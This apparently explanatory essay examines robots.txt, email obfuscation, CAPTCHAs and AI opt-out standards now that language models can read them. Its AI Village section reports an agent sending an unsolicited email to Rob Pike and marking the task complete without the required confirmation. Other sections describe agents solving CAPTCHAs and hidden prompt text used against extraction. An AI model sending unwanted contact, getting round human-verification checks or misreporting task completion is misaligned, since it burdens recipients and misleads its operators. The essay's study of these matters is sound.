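# Consent signals on the web after capable language models: obfuscation, CAPTCHAs, robots.txt and opt-out standards

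## What a consent signal on the web is

A consent signal on the web is anything a person or website publishes to indicate which uses of their data, or which kinds of contact, they accept or refuse. Some signals are explicit, such as a sentence in a site's terms of use. The best known is robots.txt, a format Martijn Koster proposed in 1994, in which site operators list the pages they ask automated visitors to leave alone. Other signals are implicit. Someone who writes an email address in a form that people can read but simple software cannot has implicitly refused automated collection. Interest in all these signals grew when companies began to train language models on text from the open web, which few people publishing there had foreseen. The same models can now read much of what older software could not, which changes how well each kind of signal works.

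The contact page of a small beekeeping association might give the secretary's email address with "at" and "dot" in place of the symbols. To send a message through the form below it, a visitor must first pass a CAPTCHA, a test designed to be easy for people and hard for software. The site's robots.txt file bars GPTBot, a program OpenAI uses to collect web pages, from every page. The terms of use, which hardly anyone opens, forbid using the site's text for artificial intelligence.

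A program that arrives at this site faces four different demands. To collect the address, it has to work out that two English words stand for punctuation; a simple harvester that searches for the @ symbol will miss them. To use the form, it has to solve the test. To follow the robots.txt rule, it only has to fetch the file first, look for its own name, and not request pages that the server would have sent it. The sentence in the terms is the hardest to act on, because software has to find it, interpret legal prose, and pass the refusal on to whoever decides what goes into a model, perhaps months later and at another company.

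### Friction, stated preferences and access control

The disguised address and the CAPTCHA are friction, which protects by making automated reading or access difficult. The robots.txt rule and the sentence in the terms are stated preferences, which anyone can read but which don't stop anyone by themselves. The association has no access control, meaning a technical barrier that withholds content from a visitor, such as a login for members or a server setting that blocks certain programs.

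The Internet Architecture Board, which looks after the long-term design of the internet, held a workshop on AI opt-outs in September 2024. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) lists declarative mechanisms (terms of service, embedded metadata, robots.txt) and active ones (paywalls, blocking of selected crawlers). The list omits friction, probably because the workshop dealt with AI training, not spam. Friction needs its own category because better machine reading affects it more directly than anything else on the association's page.

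Friction works only while people can do something that programs can't do, or can't do cheaply. People can read an email address disguised with "at" and "dot", but a language model that understands those words can read it too, and nothing else on the page prevents this. Running a model over a billion pages still costs far more than searching them for a symbol, but that cost keeps falling, so it gives little protection to an address that stays online for ten years. The CAPTCHA is a borderline case. The server does withhold the form until the visitor passes, but passing depends on ability rather than identity, so a CAPTCHA has the same weakness as the disguised address.

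The same change makes stated preferences more useful, because software can now find and sort refusals written in ordinary prose, which crawlers once could not use. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, scanned terms and legal pages from samples of 8,000 sites in each of five national web domains for wording that refuses text mining or AI training, then had a language model judge the flagged pages. The model confirmed 54 of 59. This shows that such reading is practical, but not how accurate it is, because the model's own judgement served as the check. Lawenda estimates that only between 0.005% and 0.092% of reachable sites, depending on the country, have an opt-out in their terms.

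A program that understands a refusal can still ignore it. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022), the current standard for robots.txt, states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". It adds that listing a path in the file makes the path public, so an operator who lists a private folder reveals its location. For actual protection, the standard refers operators to HTTP authentication, which requires a login.

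A login is just as strong against a visitor that reads better, but access control requires the server to identify who is visiting. The beekeepers want to admit neighbours with a swarm in the chimney, and the search engines that bring those neighbours, while keeping AI crawlers out. They cannot ask the whole public to register, so they have to tell strangers apart, largely by what the strangers disclose.

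### Crawlers, fetchers and what they do with a page

Google's documentation for site operators uses "crawler" for any program that automatically discovers and scans websites, and "fetcher" for one that typically makes a single request on a user's behalf. A crawler collects many pages for a search index or a training set. When a user of NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, adds the beekeepers' page as a source, a fetcher requests that page. Google considers such a visit the user's own, so its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt.

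Both kinds of program send a user agent, a name that identifies the program, when they request a page. Whoever runs the program chooses this name and can use somebody else's. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), which proposes a richer successor to robots.txt, lists as one of the central defects of robots.txt that it offers no way to verify that a client calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot. Site operators can also recognise Google's crawlers by their network address and the hostname registered for it. This helps operators who want to let Google in, but does little against a company that avoids notice by sending the user agent of an ordinary browser.

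How the text is used afterwards is a separate matter. Training means using content to set a model's internal parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Grounding means retrieving content when someone asks a question and basing the model's answer on it. If the association's advice on swarms goes into a training set, it becomes one of billions of small influences on the model. If an assistant retrieves the same advice for grounding, it may summarise the page and link to it, and the reader may never visit the site.

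Crawlers serve grounding as well as training, because they also build the indexes from which assistants retrieve. Chowdhury distinguishes four kinds of client: crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build a search index, agents that fetch in real time for a service such as an answer engine, and agents that fetch for one particular person. Chowdhury argues that an agent fetching for one person should inherit that person's entitlements, such as a newspaper subscription.

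Training and grounding differ most when someone changes their mind about consent. A model draws on all its parameters when it performs a task, and Nottingham and Krishnan report that nobody can isolate the contribution of one document. A condition such as "no military uses" therefore has no effect inside a general-purpose model. The developer can leave the document out or train a separate model for each combination of conditions, which soon becomes impractical. Under grounding, a new refusal can at least take effect the next time the software retrieves the page.

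*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of images and text drawn from the web archive Common Crawl. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, yet many of the source sites had rules naming its crawler. The paper hypothesizes that the owners added these rules after Common Crawl had already copied their pages.

### Whose refusal, and of what

A person can consent to contact without consenting to the use of their data, or the reverse. The beekeepers publish an address because they want enquiries, but they do not want bulk offers of garden furniture. The disguise and the CAPTCHA are there to limit unwanted contact, while the robots.txt rule and the terms concern use. A company might train a model on the page without ever writing to anybody, and a marketer might copy the address by hand, without a crawler, and send mail the secretary does not want.

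Proposed standards for AI preferences deal only with how content is used. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines three categories: AI training, AI use and search. None of them covers contact, so a site that adopted the whole vocabulary would still have no way to state who may write to its secretary.

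It is also not obvious whose wishes a signal expresses. The association's site carries members' names, a photograph from the honey show and an article by someone who has since left. The secretary, or a nephew who set up the site, controls robots.txt for all of them. On a large platform, whoever controls the signal is even further removed from the people whose content it covers. Nottingham and Krishnan note that the administrator of a social media site may not let users express their preferences fully, or at all. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) points out that the phrase "AI preferences" has widened the group from those who hold rights in content to those who merely hold the content, with legal effects that vary from place to place. Keller and Thomson therefore tell recipients to infer from a preference in robots.txt only that it came from a server.

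The operator may not have written the file either. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled 3,445,751 reachable sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains and found an AI opt-out on 45,837 of them. Lawenda then matched the files against the templates of known platforms and hosting companies, whose default settings accounted for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. Lawenda calls this delegated consent. In the beekeepers' case, a hosting company would have refused AI training for them without the secretary's knowledge and without anyone asking the members.

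### Consent and the failure to opt out

Far more often, a site or a person has said nothing. Whether silence amounts to consent is an old dispute in privacy law. Consent matters because it changes the character of an act. Entering someone's house, for example, is trespass unless they consent. The most useful account of the dispute is *Murky Consent* (2024), in which the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that the law finds consent on very thin evidence.

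In the United States the usual approach is notice and choice: an organisation posts a privacy notice and treats people as consenting if they carry on or do not opt out. Solove rejects this inference: "Inaction is not an indication of consent; it signifies nothing." People do not read the notices and could not if they tried, since one estimate from 2008 put the time needed at about 200 hours a year. In one survey of bank customers, 0.5% had used their right to opt out, but it would be unreasonable to infer that the rest had considered the matter and agreed.

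European data protection law requires express consent, an affirmative act such as ticking a box. Solove thinks this is better but still mostly fictitious, because people click to make cookie banners disappear, thousands of organisations ask for consent, and even experts cannot foresee what an algorithm will do with the data. A recorded click may even make things worse by letting an organisation feel entitled to more. Solove does not want to abolish consent and have the state decide every use of personal data, since some people want to trade their data for a discount and should be free to.

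Solove proposes recognising "murky consent", a middle position between consent and its absence, which would give an organisation only a weak and limited licence. The organisation would also have four duties: to obtain consent without trickery and by means that become stricter as the risk rises, not to thwart people's reasonable expectations, to put their interests before its own, and not to expose them or society to unreasonable risk. In an example about AI, Solove argues that a company that adds a line about training algorithms to its privacy notice would gain nothing by it if people did not reasonably expect that use.

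Solove confines the argument to personal data, and the four duties fall on organisations that seek consent, which crawler operators usually don't. But the point about inaction also applies to websites. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may fetch any page that no rule covers, so silence counts as permission. That was a fair interpretation when the crawlers belonged to search engines, which sent visitors back. Participants in the 2024 workshop saw no such exchange in AI training, and some worried that people who had never heard of language models have their work used because it carries no preference. Keller and Thomson's draft instead records a missing preference as "unknown" and lets the recipient choose what to do about it.

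Lawenda's data show how often site owners keep the default setting. On platforms that switched the AI opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners had to switch it on themselves. These rates are weak evidence of what owners want. Some may have left the opt-out off deliberately to stay visible in AI search, and many whose sites refuse by default have presumably never seen the setting.

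Doubtful refusal differs from doubtful consent, though, because a blanket "no" is the one preference that a simple signal can express without much distortion. Solove doubts that software could ever weigh the risks and benefits of each use on a person's behalf, and notes that earlier attempts to automate privacy choices, such as the Do Not Track browser setting, became irrelevant. But Solove grants that a person who wants to refuse everything can have that choice carried out easily and broadly.

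### Four questions for judging a signal

Four questions apply to every signal on the beekeepers' site and to the more elaborate ones that standards bodies and companies have proposed: can the recipient read the signal, can the recipient tell who it comes from, can anyone detect a breach, and does a breach have a consequence?

To read a consent signal, software must first find it. Keller and Thomson observe that a recipient will not know about a preference, however clearly worded, if its software does not support the method used to attach it. Friction works the opposite way, since a disguised email address protects its owner only while harvesting software cannot read it.

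It matters who wrote a consent signal, because a refusal from an article's author deserves a different weight from a line in a hosting company's template. Servers also need to know who is visiting them. Chowdhury proposes that crawlers cryptographically sign each request and declare a purpose in it, but acknowledges that the signature proves only who made the declaration, which may still be false.

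The main weakness of stated preferences is that violations are hard to detect. A server log records requests, so the association could notice GPTBot fetching a page that robots.txt closes to it, provided the program used its own name. But the log doesn't show what happened to the text afterward. At the workshop, the most noted reason for distrust was the lack of any way to monitor compliance. According to Chowdhury, a server can check identity and payment before it delivers a page, and some misconduct leaves evidence after delivery, as when a service that promised only to quote a page reproduces all of it. Chowdhury leaves the question of whether a company trained on the page to contracts, because no web protocol can govern a copy that has left the server.

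Someone who breaches a consent signal might lose a lawsuit, if copyright or privacy law backs the signal, or lose access, if an operator can block them. A standard for expressing preferences provides neither consequence. The charter of the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* working group, for which Keller and Thomson are writing, excludes technical enforcement, the authentication of crawlers and the auditing of AI training. Even if every site and developer adopted the group's vocabulary, the beekeepers would still have no way to find out whether anyone had kept to it.

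## Hiding contact details from machines, and software that can read them

Disguising an email address, as the beekeepers' secretary does by writing "at" and "dot", doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. Spammers would ignore a polite request, so the disguise has to defeat their software. It has done this remarkably well for more than twenty years, mostly because the software is crude. Language models can read such disguises, and they have also made possible a kind of sender the secretary never had in mind, a program that writes a single personal letter.

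### What each disguise relied on

Spammers collect email addresses with harvesters, programs that follow links from page to page and copy any text that looks like an address. The simplest kind downloads a page's source code, the text that a server sends and a browser turns into the visible page, and searches it for a fixed pattern: some characters, an @ sign, more characters, a dot and an ending such as "com".

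Writing "name at domain dot com" removes the "@" and the dot that an address harvester searches for. This works unless the harvester's programmer has added a list of substitutions, which is a small job. An address shown as an image contains no text to search. To read it, a harvester needs optical character recognition, software that turns pictures of letters into text, and has to run it on every image it finds, since any of them might contain an address.

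Encoded links keep the address in the page's source code but write it in numbers. HTML, the language of web pages, lets an author write any letter as a numeric code, which browsers convert back, so visitors see and click an ordinary link. Decoding takes one standard function, so the method worked only if the programmers who wrote harvesters didn't bother to use it. List Apart's *Win the SPAM Arms Race*, an early guide for web designers, suggested wrapping the codes in a script as well. A script can also assemble the address from fragments when the browser runs the page's JavaScript, so a harvester that reads the source code without running it never gets the whole address.

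A contact form can keep the address off the page, because the server forwards the visitor's message. A harvester won't find the address there however well it reads the page, but a program can still fill in the form, which is why so many forms include a CAPTCHA.

Some disguises also make addresses harder for people to use. Mortensen (2026) points out in *Email address obfuscation* that visitors have to retype an address shown as an image, and that people who can't see the image can't write to it at all.

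### Two decades of spam counts

In the summer of 2002 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, created more than 250 email addresses, used each in only one place, and waited six months. *Why Am I Getting All This Spam?* (2003) reports that 8,842 spam messages arrived, 8,609 of them at addresses posted in plain text on three public websites. Disguised addresses on the same sites, some with words in place of symbols and some written in numeric codes, received none. The group concluded that harvesters could not yet collect such addresses, and warned that this might change.

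The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, got a similar result in 2005. Its staff posted new addresses on 50 sites, including message boards, blogs and chat rooms. After five weeks, the plain addresses had received more than 6,400 spam messages and the "masked" ones had received one. The comparison is weak because only four addresses were masked, according to ASIS's *Web Sites Provide Rich Harvest for Spammers* (2006). eWeek's *FTC Touts Anti-Spam Technologies* cited an end note in which the agency described at least one harvesting program that seemed to turn "at" and "dot" back into symbols, so the FTC already knew of this weakness when it recommended masking.

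In *Harvesting experiment (2)*, Leroy (2004) put one address per disguise on a single page and left it online for 21 months. Spam reached the undisguised addresses after three days and the links written in numeric codes after twelve days. Leroy listed no spam for the plain-text address with "AT" and "DOT" or for the one that a script assembled. One address per method is very little evidence, but it makes sense that the encoded links failed early, since they were the easiest to undo automatically.

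Mortensen runs a present-day version of the same test. Mortensen's web page describes the disguises and uses each one to protect a different working address, so incoming spam shows which disguise has failed. Mortensen counts spammers rather than messages so that one busy sender can't dominate the results. By April 2026, 426 spammers had found the unprotected plain-text address. Writing "AT" and "DOT" had stopped 96% of them, so about 17 got through. Numeric codes had stopped 95%. Images and addresses assembled by a script had stopped 100%, though the figures are given only in whole percentages. Mortensen attributes the results to the vast majority of harvesters being extremely basic, and says the old tricks work about as well as they ever did.

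These figures measure what bulk spammers bother to do. A spammer who can collect millions of plain addresses gains little from decoding the obfuscated ones. The figures provide almost no evidence about a program that looks for one person's address to send a single email, because such a program has no reason to write to Mortensen's traps.

### What language models recover

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, tested ten language models on extracting contact details and other personal facts from web profiles. OpenAI's GPT-4 extracted every email address and 98% of the phone numbers from 100 invented profiles, though these may have been easy for it because it had also written them. Vicuna-7B, a much smaller model, extracted 65% of the email addresses and 95% of the phone numbers. The models beat pattern matching and keyword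 search in almost every scenario. The older tools struggled most with details such as occupation and affiliation, which have no fixed format, so software has to understand the surrounding sentence to find them.

The same study tested the traditional disguises for email addresses, including substituted symbols and images. Text that is invisible to human visitors and instructs a language model to give a wrong answer protected the addresses better than any of them. Unlike the older disguises, this defence affects only software that can read and follow instructions. A simple harvester that searches for the @ sign would still collect the address, so a page would need an old disguise as well. Liu and colleagues found that attempts to get round the hidden text had limited success, but they tested models from 2024.

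The closest recent work on disguises people actually use is *Beyond "[at]"* (Huang, Li and Liu, 2026), which examined the homepages of computer scientists in September 2026 and found an email address for 17,712 of them. Of these, 53.8% gave the address in plain form, 23.5% replaced or separated symbols, 18.6% relied on code such as a script or a link behind an "Email" icon, and 4.1% described the address in words, for instance by telling the reader to insert the scholar's surname. A few wrote it as a formula or a computer command.

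From these labels Huang and colleagues estimated how many scholars' addresses software could recover at each level of ability:

| What the software can do | Share of scholars covered |
|---|---|
| Match plain addresses in text | 52.1% |
| Also convert "at", "dot" and similar substitutions | 75.3% |
| Also run scripts and decode links | 93.8% |
| Also read images | 95.9% |

The remaining 4.1% are the descriptions, which a person or program has to understand. Language models can do this. Huang and colleagues first ran fixed rules over every page, then passed the unresolved pages to two language models, and finally used a browsing agent to look for whatever was still missing. The models recovered 2,593 addresses that the rules had not resolved. About 450 of these (17.3%) were descriptions, compared with 0.7% of the addresses the rules recovered.

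Nobody knows how many addresses the whole system missed, and Huang and colleagues suspect that images and written instructions are overrepresented among them. The percentages in the table also hold only if the software has already reached the right page. Neither study tested a language model on live disguised addresses and then counted the resulting spam, as the earlier experiments did with ordinary harvesters. Huang and colleagues leave trials with real collectors to future work.

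Their timings suggest why Mortensen's spammers have been slow to upgrade. The rules processed 32,413 records in about 32 minutes on four processor cores, while the language models handled about 48 pages a minute. That twentyfold difference in speed matters to someone harvesting half the web, but is negligible to someone looking for one address.

### The AI Village email to Rob Pike

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents, each with its own computer and Gmail account, pursue goals set by a nonprofit called Sage. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page on one of these goals, reproduces the message that set it. On 22 December 2025, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week. An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that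 the recipient appreciated it. The message didn't mention email or set any rule about approaching strangers.

The project publishes its agents' transcripts, so what followed is unusually well documented. The programmer Simon Willison downloaded them, extracted the relevant log and published it with timestamps in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025). At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 logged that it had found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Six minutes later it logged a thank-you email as sent. The message in Pike's screenshot is timestamped 43 minutes past the hour, which matches the log.

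The agent took Pike's email address from a public record of a change to the Go project, not from a contact page. GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, keeps these records, which can include the author's email address. The address was in plain form, so the case doesn't show whether a disguise would have worked. If anything had kept strangers away, it was that few people would look there for an address just to say thank you.

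The email praised Pike's software and books. It named the model as its sender and ended with a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system. Pike still wrote on Bluesky, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, answered a similar email with an open letter, *Thanks AI!* He predicted that such agents would flood what remains of human communication and make people suspicious of any message from someone not in the same room.

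AI Digest's page also reports complaints from two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, whose entire reply was "Stop." Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the page's narrative, which carries a warning about inaccuracies and places both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day. According to the agent's log, however, the email to van Rossum went out at 10:28 a.m. Pacific time (18:28 UTC), so he cannot have replied by 18:10. The complaints themselves are plausible, and the page quotes an agent discussing them.

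The log also shows that the agent departed from Binksmith's instructions. It marked the act as complete after checking that the message was in the Sent folder, although Pike had not confirmed appreciating it.

Binksmith changed the agents' prompt the next day to forbid unsolicited emails, and admitted that the change should probably have come sooner. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published that November, had already described two weeks in which agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The agents had made up most of the addresses, which accidentally limited delivery to a few dozen messages. By Christmas an agent could look up real addresses, which removed that limit.

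The operators later went further by requiring agents to request approval before contacting real people, according to the AI Village FAQ of June 2026. Each request must give the recipient and the text. The operators approve a message only if they expect it to provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the system because agents often overestimated that value or failed to consider it. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt.

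Willison at first thought a prompt was too weak a remedy and would have preferred to disable the email accounts. But an agent with free use of a browser could open a new account elsewhere, so some instruction was unavoidable. The approval system, at least as the FAQ describes it, also relies on the agent's obedience, because after a refusal the operators tell the agent not to send the message.

### What a disguised address asks for

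The Center for Democracy & Technology explained in 2003 that disguising an address keeps automated tools from recognising it while still letting other people easily reach the owner. The disguise therefore shouldn't be treated as a refusal that agents such as these should respect. Someone who wants no email can leave the address off the page. Huang and colleagues, for example, print their corresponding author's address with "(at)", although readers are supposed to write to that person.

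An email address disguised with "at" and "dot" invites some contact and discourages some, but it is hard to say which. In 2003 this hardly mattered, because the program that read the address belonged to someone who wanted to send bulk mail. Software now reads such addresses for other reasons too. If a neighbour with a swarm in the chimney asks an AI assistant to find the beekeepers' address and write to them, the secretary receives exactly the kind of letter the address is there for. But an agent that has to fill a week with acts of kindness might send an equally personal letter that no human being wanted to send, and the disguise can't block that letter without also blocking the neighbour's.

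It is also unclear whether the second letter counts as individual. It was written for Pike, but it was the agent's third such message that morning, and AI Digest counts 157 acts of kindness across the group by the end of Christmas Day. Personal letters used to be scarce because each took somebody's time, so a recipient could treat the effort as a sign that the sender meant it. An agent can tailor every letter in a mass mailing, and a recipient can't tell from one tailored letter that the others exist.

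One reply is that a public address invites contact and that an unwanted thank-you note is trivial. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, argued this during the Pike affair, objecting to the idea that such an email affects anyone "without consent". Binksmith, too, thought the emails had wasted little time. Some people take such messages in good humour. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier received two emails about online security from senders describing themselves as autonomous AI agents. He published both in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, while accepting that a person might have been behind them.

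The reply is sound for an address published to hear from strangers. An agent in the Village also thanked the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, at an address for its whole team, and it's hard to see what rule that broke, even if the team didn't want the message. The reply is much weaker for Pike's address, which was public because it recorded who had changed some code. People can reasonably expect others to use an address for roughly the purpose for which it is public. By that standard, the beekeepers' contact page matters more than the disguise on their address, because the page shows that they want to hear about bees.

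A disguised email address, like a rule in robots.txt, may be the result of a default that someone else set. Huang and colleagues found that two scholars whose pages shared a host presented their addresses in the same broad way 67.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for two scholars at the same institution whose pages were on different hosts. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of other sites, encodes addresses automatically, and its service covered 547 of the scholars. Many others had an "Email" icon, which hides the address from crude software without anyone intending it. Of the scholars whose main address was not in plain form, 6.2% had the same address in plain text somewhere else.

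An explicit request worked better in the 2002 experiment. The Center for Democracy & Technology used its preference settings with 31 web businesses to say it no longer wanted their email, and 26 stopped within two weeks. Unlike most spammers, those were known companies with reputations to lose. But the people who run AI agents are often identifiable, as Sage was, and their software can read an ordinary sentence. The secretary could write beside the address that the association welcomes questions about bees but does not want unsolicited mail from AI agents. The first commenter on Schneier's post similarly suggested spreading the word online, before the next training run, that Bruce doesn't respond to emails from AI agents.

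## CAPTCHAs and other tests for human visitors

The beekeepers rely on a CAPTCHA to stop programs from sending messages through their contact form. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the idea behind it as economic, because the task requires little effort from a person and a lot from software.

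Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type distorted letters. Once software could read those, providers moved on to photographs, in which visitors pick out objects such as traffic lights, and then to small games, such as turning an object the right way up. Newer tests are invisible to most visitors. The provider collects data about the browser, its cookies and the visitor's behaviour, and estimates how likely the visitor is to be human. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives this estimate as a score from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human). Cloudflare's Turnstile runs checks on the browser in the background and shows at most a checkbox.

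Most CAPTCHAs now score visitors. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found at least one of the four main CAPTCHA services on 35,786 of 350,174 popular landing pages. Of those pages, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, which relies on scoring, and 25% used reCAPTCHA v2, which falls back on image puzzles. Sites usually put CAPTCHAs on sign-up and login pages, so more sites use them than these figures show.

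### From page load to admission

Suppose a neighbour opens the beekeepers' form. The page loads a script from the CAPTCHA provider and a public key identifying the association's site. The script gathers data and sends it to the provider, which either lets the neighbour through or, in the puzzle design, presents a challenge. The provider then issues a short-lived string of characters called a token, which the browser sends with the message. The association's server sends the token and a secret key to the provider, which replies with a yes or no, or with a score. The server makes the final decision, and with reCAPTCHA v3 the usual threshold is 0.5, though each site can set its own.

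The server cannot identify who solved a CAPTCHA puzzle. It may have been the visitor, a program, or someone in another country working for a solving service. A score-based test is harder to outsource because the score depends on the browser session that produced the token.

Ousat and colleagues ran the same AI agents in several browser set-ups, with 20 trials of each. Two of the agents, Browser-Use and Skyvern, failed reCAPTCHA v3 every time, both in a private Chrome window and with a newly created Google account. In a Chrome profile with an established account and a history of ordinary use, they passed at least 18 times. In this experiment, the reCAPTCHA score tracked how much Google knew about the browser. That puts people who clear their cookies or avoid Google accounts at a disadvantage, because Google has less history on them than on a program running in an established profile.

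### What people and machines score

Software had caught up with people at solving common CAPTCHAs before most of today's AI agents existed. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of 1,400 people who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs with those of the best published attacks. People got 81% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles right and took 15 to 26 seconds each, while software got 85% right and took 17.5 seconds each. On distorted text, software reached 99.8% accuracy in under a second, while people took 9 to 15 seconds and often disagreed about the letters. The comparison is loose because the software figures came from other experiments on other puzzles.

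In the same study, solving time rose by 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a seventy-year-old needed about four and a half seconds longer than a twenty-year-old. In a follow-up, 30% of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, even though they were being paid. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), which followed more than 3,600 users of a university's account service for 13 months, concluded that sites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2.

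A year later, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) described a program that used image-recognition models to solve 100% of reCAPTCHAv2 challenges, up from 68–71% in earlier work. The program needed about as many challenges as people did to pass. The researchers also found evidence that reCAPTCHAv2 relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, which fits what Ousat and colleagues later saw in v3.

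After these specialised solvers, researchers began to test general agents, which look at a page and click on it as a person would. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) gathered puzzles for this purpose, including jigsaws, counting tasks and drag-and-drop games. Scores on this collection go out of date quickly. *CaptchaAgent*, published in October 2026, reports 46.8% on the collection's 225 puzzles, but it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues had already found in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that newer models solved some of the older puzzle types every time and scored 80–90% on one called Bingo, in which the solver swaps two cells to complete a line.

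Liu and colleagues responded with 27 new types of puzzle that depend on motion, shadows, hidden layers or precise dragging. People solved 98.8% of them, in 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9% and cost $3,122 to run, which is more than $100 per solved puzzle. The gap is partly a result of how the puzzles were chosen, because the researchers kept only types on which another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 30% and people scored above 90%. The models also date from late 2025, and several generations have followed them, so the result doesn't show that these puzzles are hard for machines today.

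Some puzzles can also check how the visitor reached the answer. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on ten puzzle types in June. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% when only the answer counted. On the eight types where the researchers could also check for a plausible trail of clicks and drags, requiring one lowered its score from 88% to 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under that requirement, with 45%. The researchers wrote their own rules for a plausible trail, so these figures don't carry over to any deployed CAPTCHA.

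The newest large test on a live service, *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026), is less encouraging for site owners. It ran free image models on an ordinary laptop through 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions, using fresh browsers with no Google account. The models passed 92.6% of the sessions, and the successful ones took a median of three puzzles and 57 seconds. Under the researchers' strict marking, the same models got only 58% of one kind of image puzzle and 43.5% of the other exactly right, but Google marks more leniently and lets visitors try again. If the attempts were independent, a solver with a 43.5% chance each time would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.565⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries.

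Changing the images in a CAPTCHA delays automated solvers only briefly. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of a solver that trains a fast image detector on the answers of a slower, more general model. Altered images could reduce the detector's accuracy to 0%, but the general model could still read them, and the solver used its answers to retrain the detector. In a simulated year of monthly changes, the solver recovered every time.

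### What a solved CAPTCHA costs

Bot operators could already pay people to solve CAPTCHAs before capable language models arrived. Solving services take in a challenge and return a valid token, using human workers, software or both. Ousat and colleagues tested seven of these services, and all seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 in every one of 100 trials. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand solves. One of the slower services, whose solving times are consistent with human workers, charges about $2 per thousand.

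At $2 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, a spammer who sends 10,000 messages through web forms pays $20 to have the tests solved. If one recipient in 10,000 buys something and the sale brings in $50, the mailing still makes money. The CAPTCHA deters only spam that earns less than a fifth of a cent per message. A legitimate visitor who spends 20 seconds picking out traffic lights loses about four cents' worth of time at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That is about twenty times what the spammer spends per message, although the test was meant to burden spammers more than legitimate visitors.

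It would be natural to assume that AI models have made solving cheaper still. The prices in Sivakorn and Gottlieb's paper, which also quotes an earlier result for GPT-4o, show that this depends on the model:

| Solver | Price per puzzle | Success rate | Cost per 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower solving service | $0.002 | 100% | $2 |
| GPT-4o agent, 26 puzzle types | $0.024 | 60.7% | $40 |
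| Claude Sonnet 5, nine separate pictures | $0.150 | 95.5% | $157 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, one picture in 16 squares | $0.268 | 50.5% | $531 |
| Free models on a laptop | almost nothing | 92.6% of sessions | about a cent of electricity |

The last column divides price by success rate. A large commercial model costs far more than the people it might replace, at least when it solves the puzzle as an agent that rereads its instructions at every step. The free models cost almost nothing to run. At the speeds Sivakorn and Gottlieb measured, one laptop running nonstop would pass about 830 sessions a day, unless Google flagged it as suspicious first. Buying the same number from the slower service would cost less than $2, so cheap models save a professional spammer little.

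Capable language models make a bigger difference to people outside the spam business than to spammers. Sivakorn and Gottlieb got Claude Sonnet 5 to solve puzzles by giving it instructions in plain English, without writing recognition code. An agent working on another task can solve a CAPTCHA it encounters, without anyone deciding beforehand to pay for that. Using a solving service also meant finding one, opening an account and connecting it to a program, which was enough trouble to keep out people who weren't in the spam business.

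Better puzzles would not stop anyone who pays to have them solved. People solved nearly all the new designs by Liu and colleagues, so a solving service could hire people to do the same. The services had serious difficulty only with tests that score visitors. On reCAPTCHA v3, they succeeded in 23% of trials on average, and the best service succeeded in 63%.

### What agents do when they meet one

AI companies differ on whether their agents should solve CAPTCHAs. According to Ousat and colleagues, the makers of Browser-Use and Skyvern document their own CAPTCHA-solving systems, so their customers get CAPTCHA solving as part of the product. In the same study, Perplexity's browser assistant, Comet, refused every trial. It would not fill in or submit the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Its refusal was therefore about logging in and may not extend to a CAPTCHA on a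 contact form.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes general safeguards for an early browsing agent, which refuses high-risk tasks, asks for confirmation before critical actions, and works under active monitoring. Rules like these sort actions by the harm they might do. Clicking a CAPTCHA checkbox during a harmless task would rate as barely harmful, even though the site put the checkbox there to keep software out.

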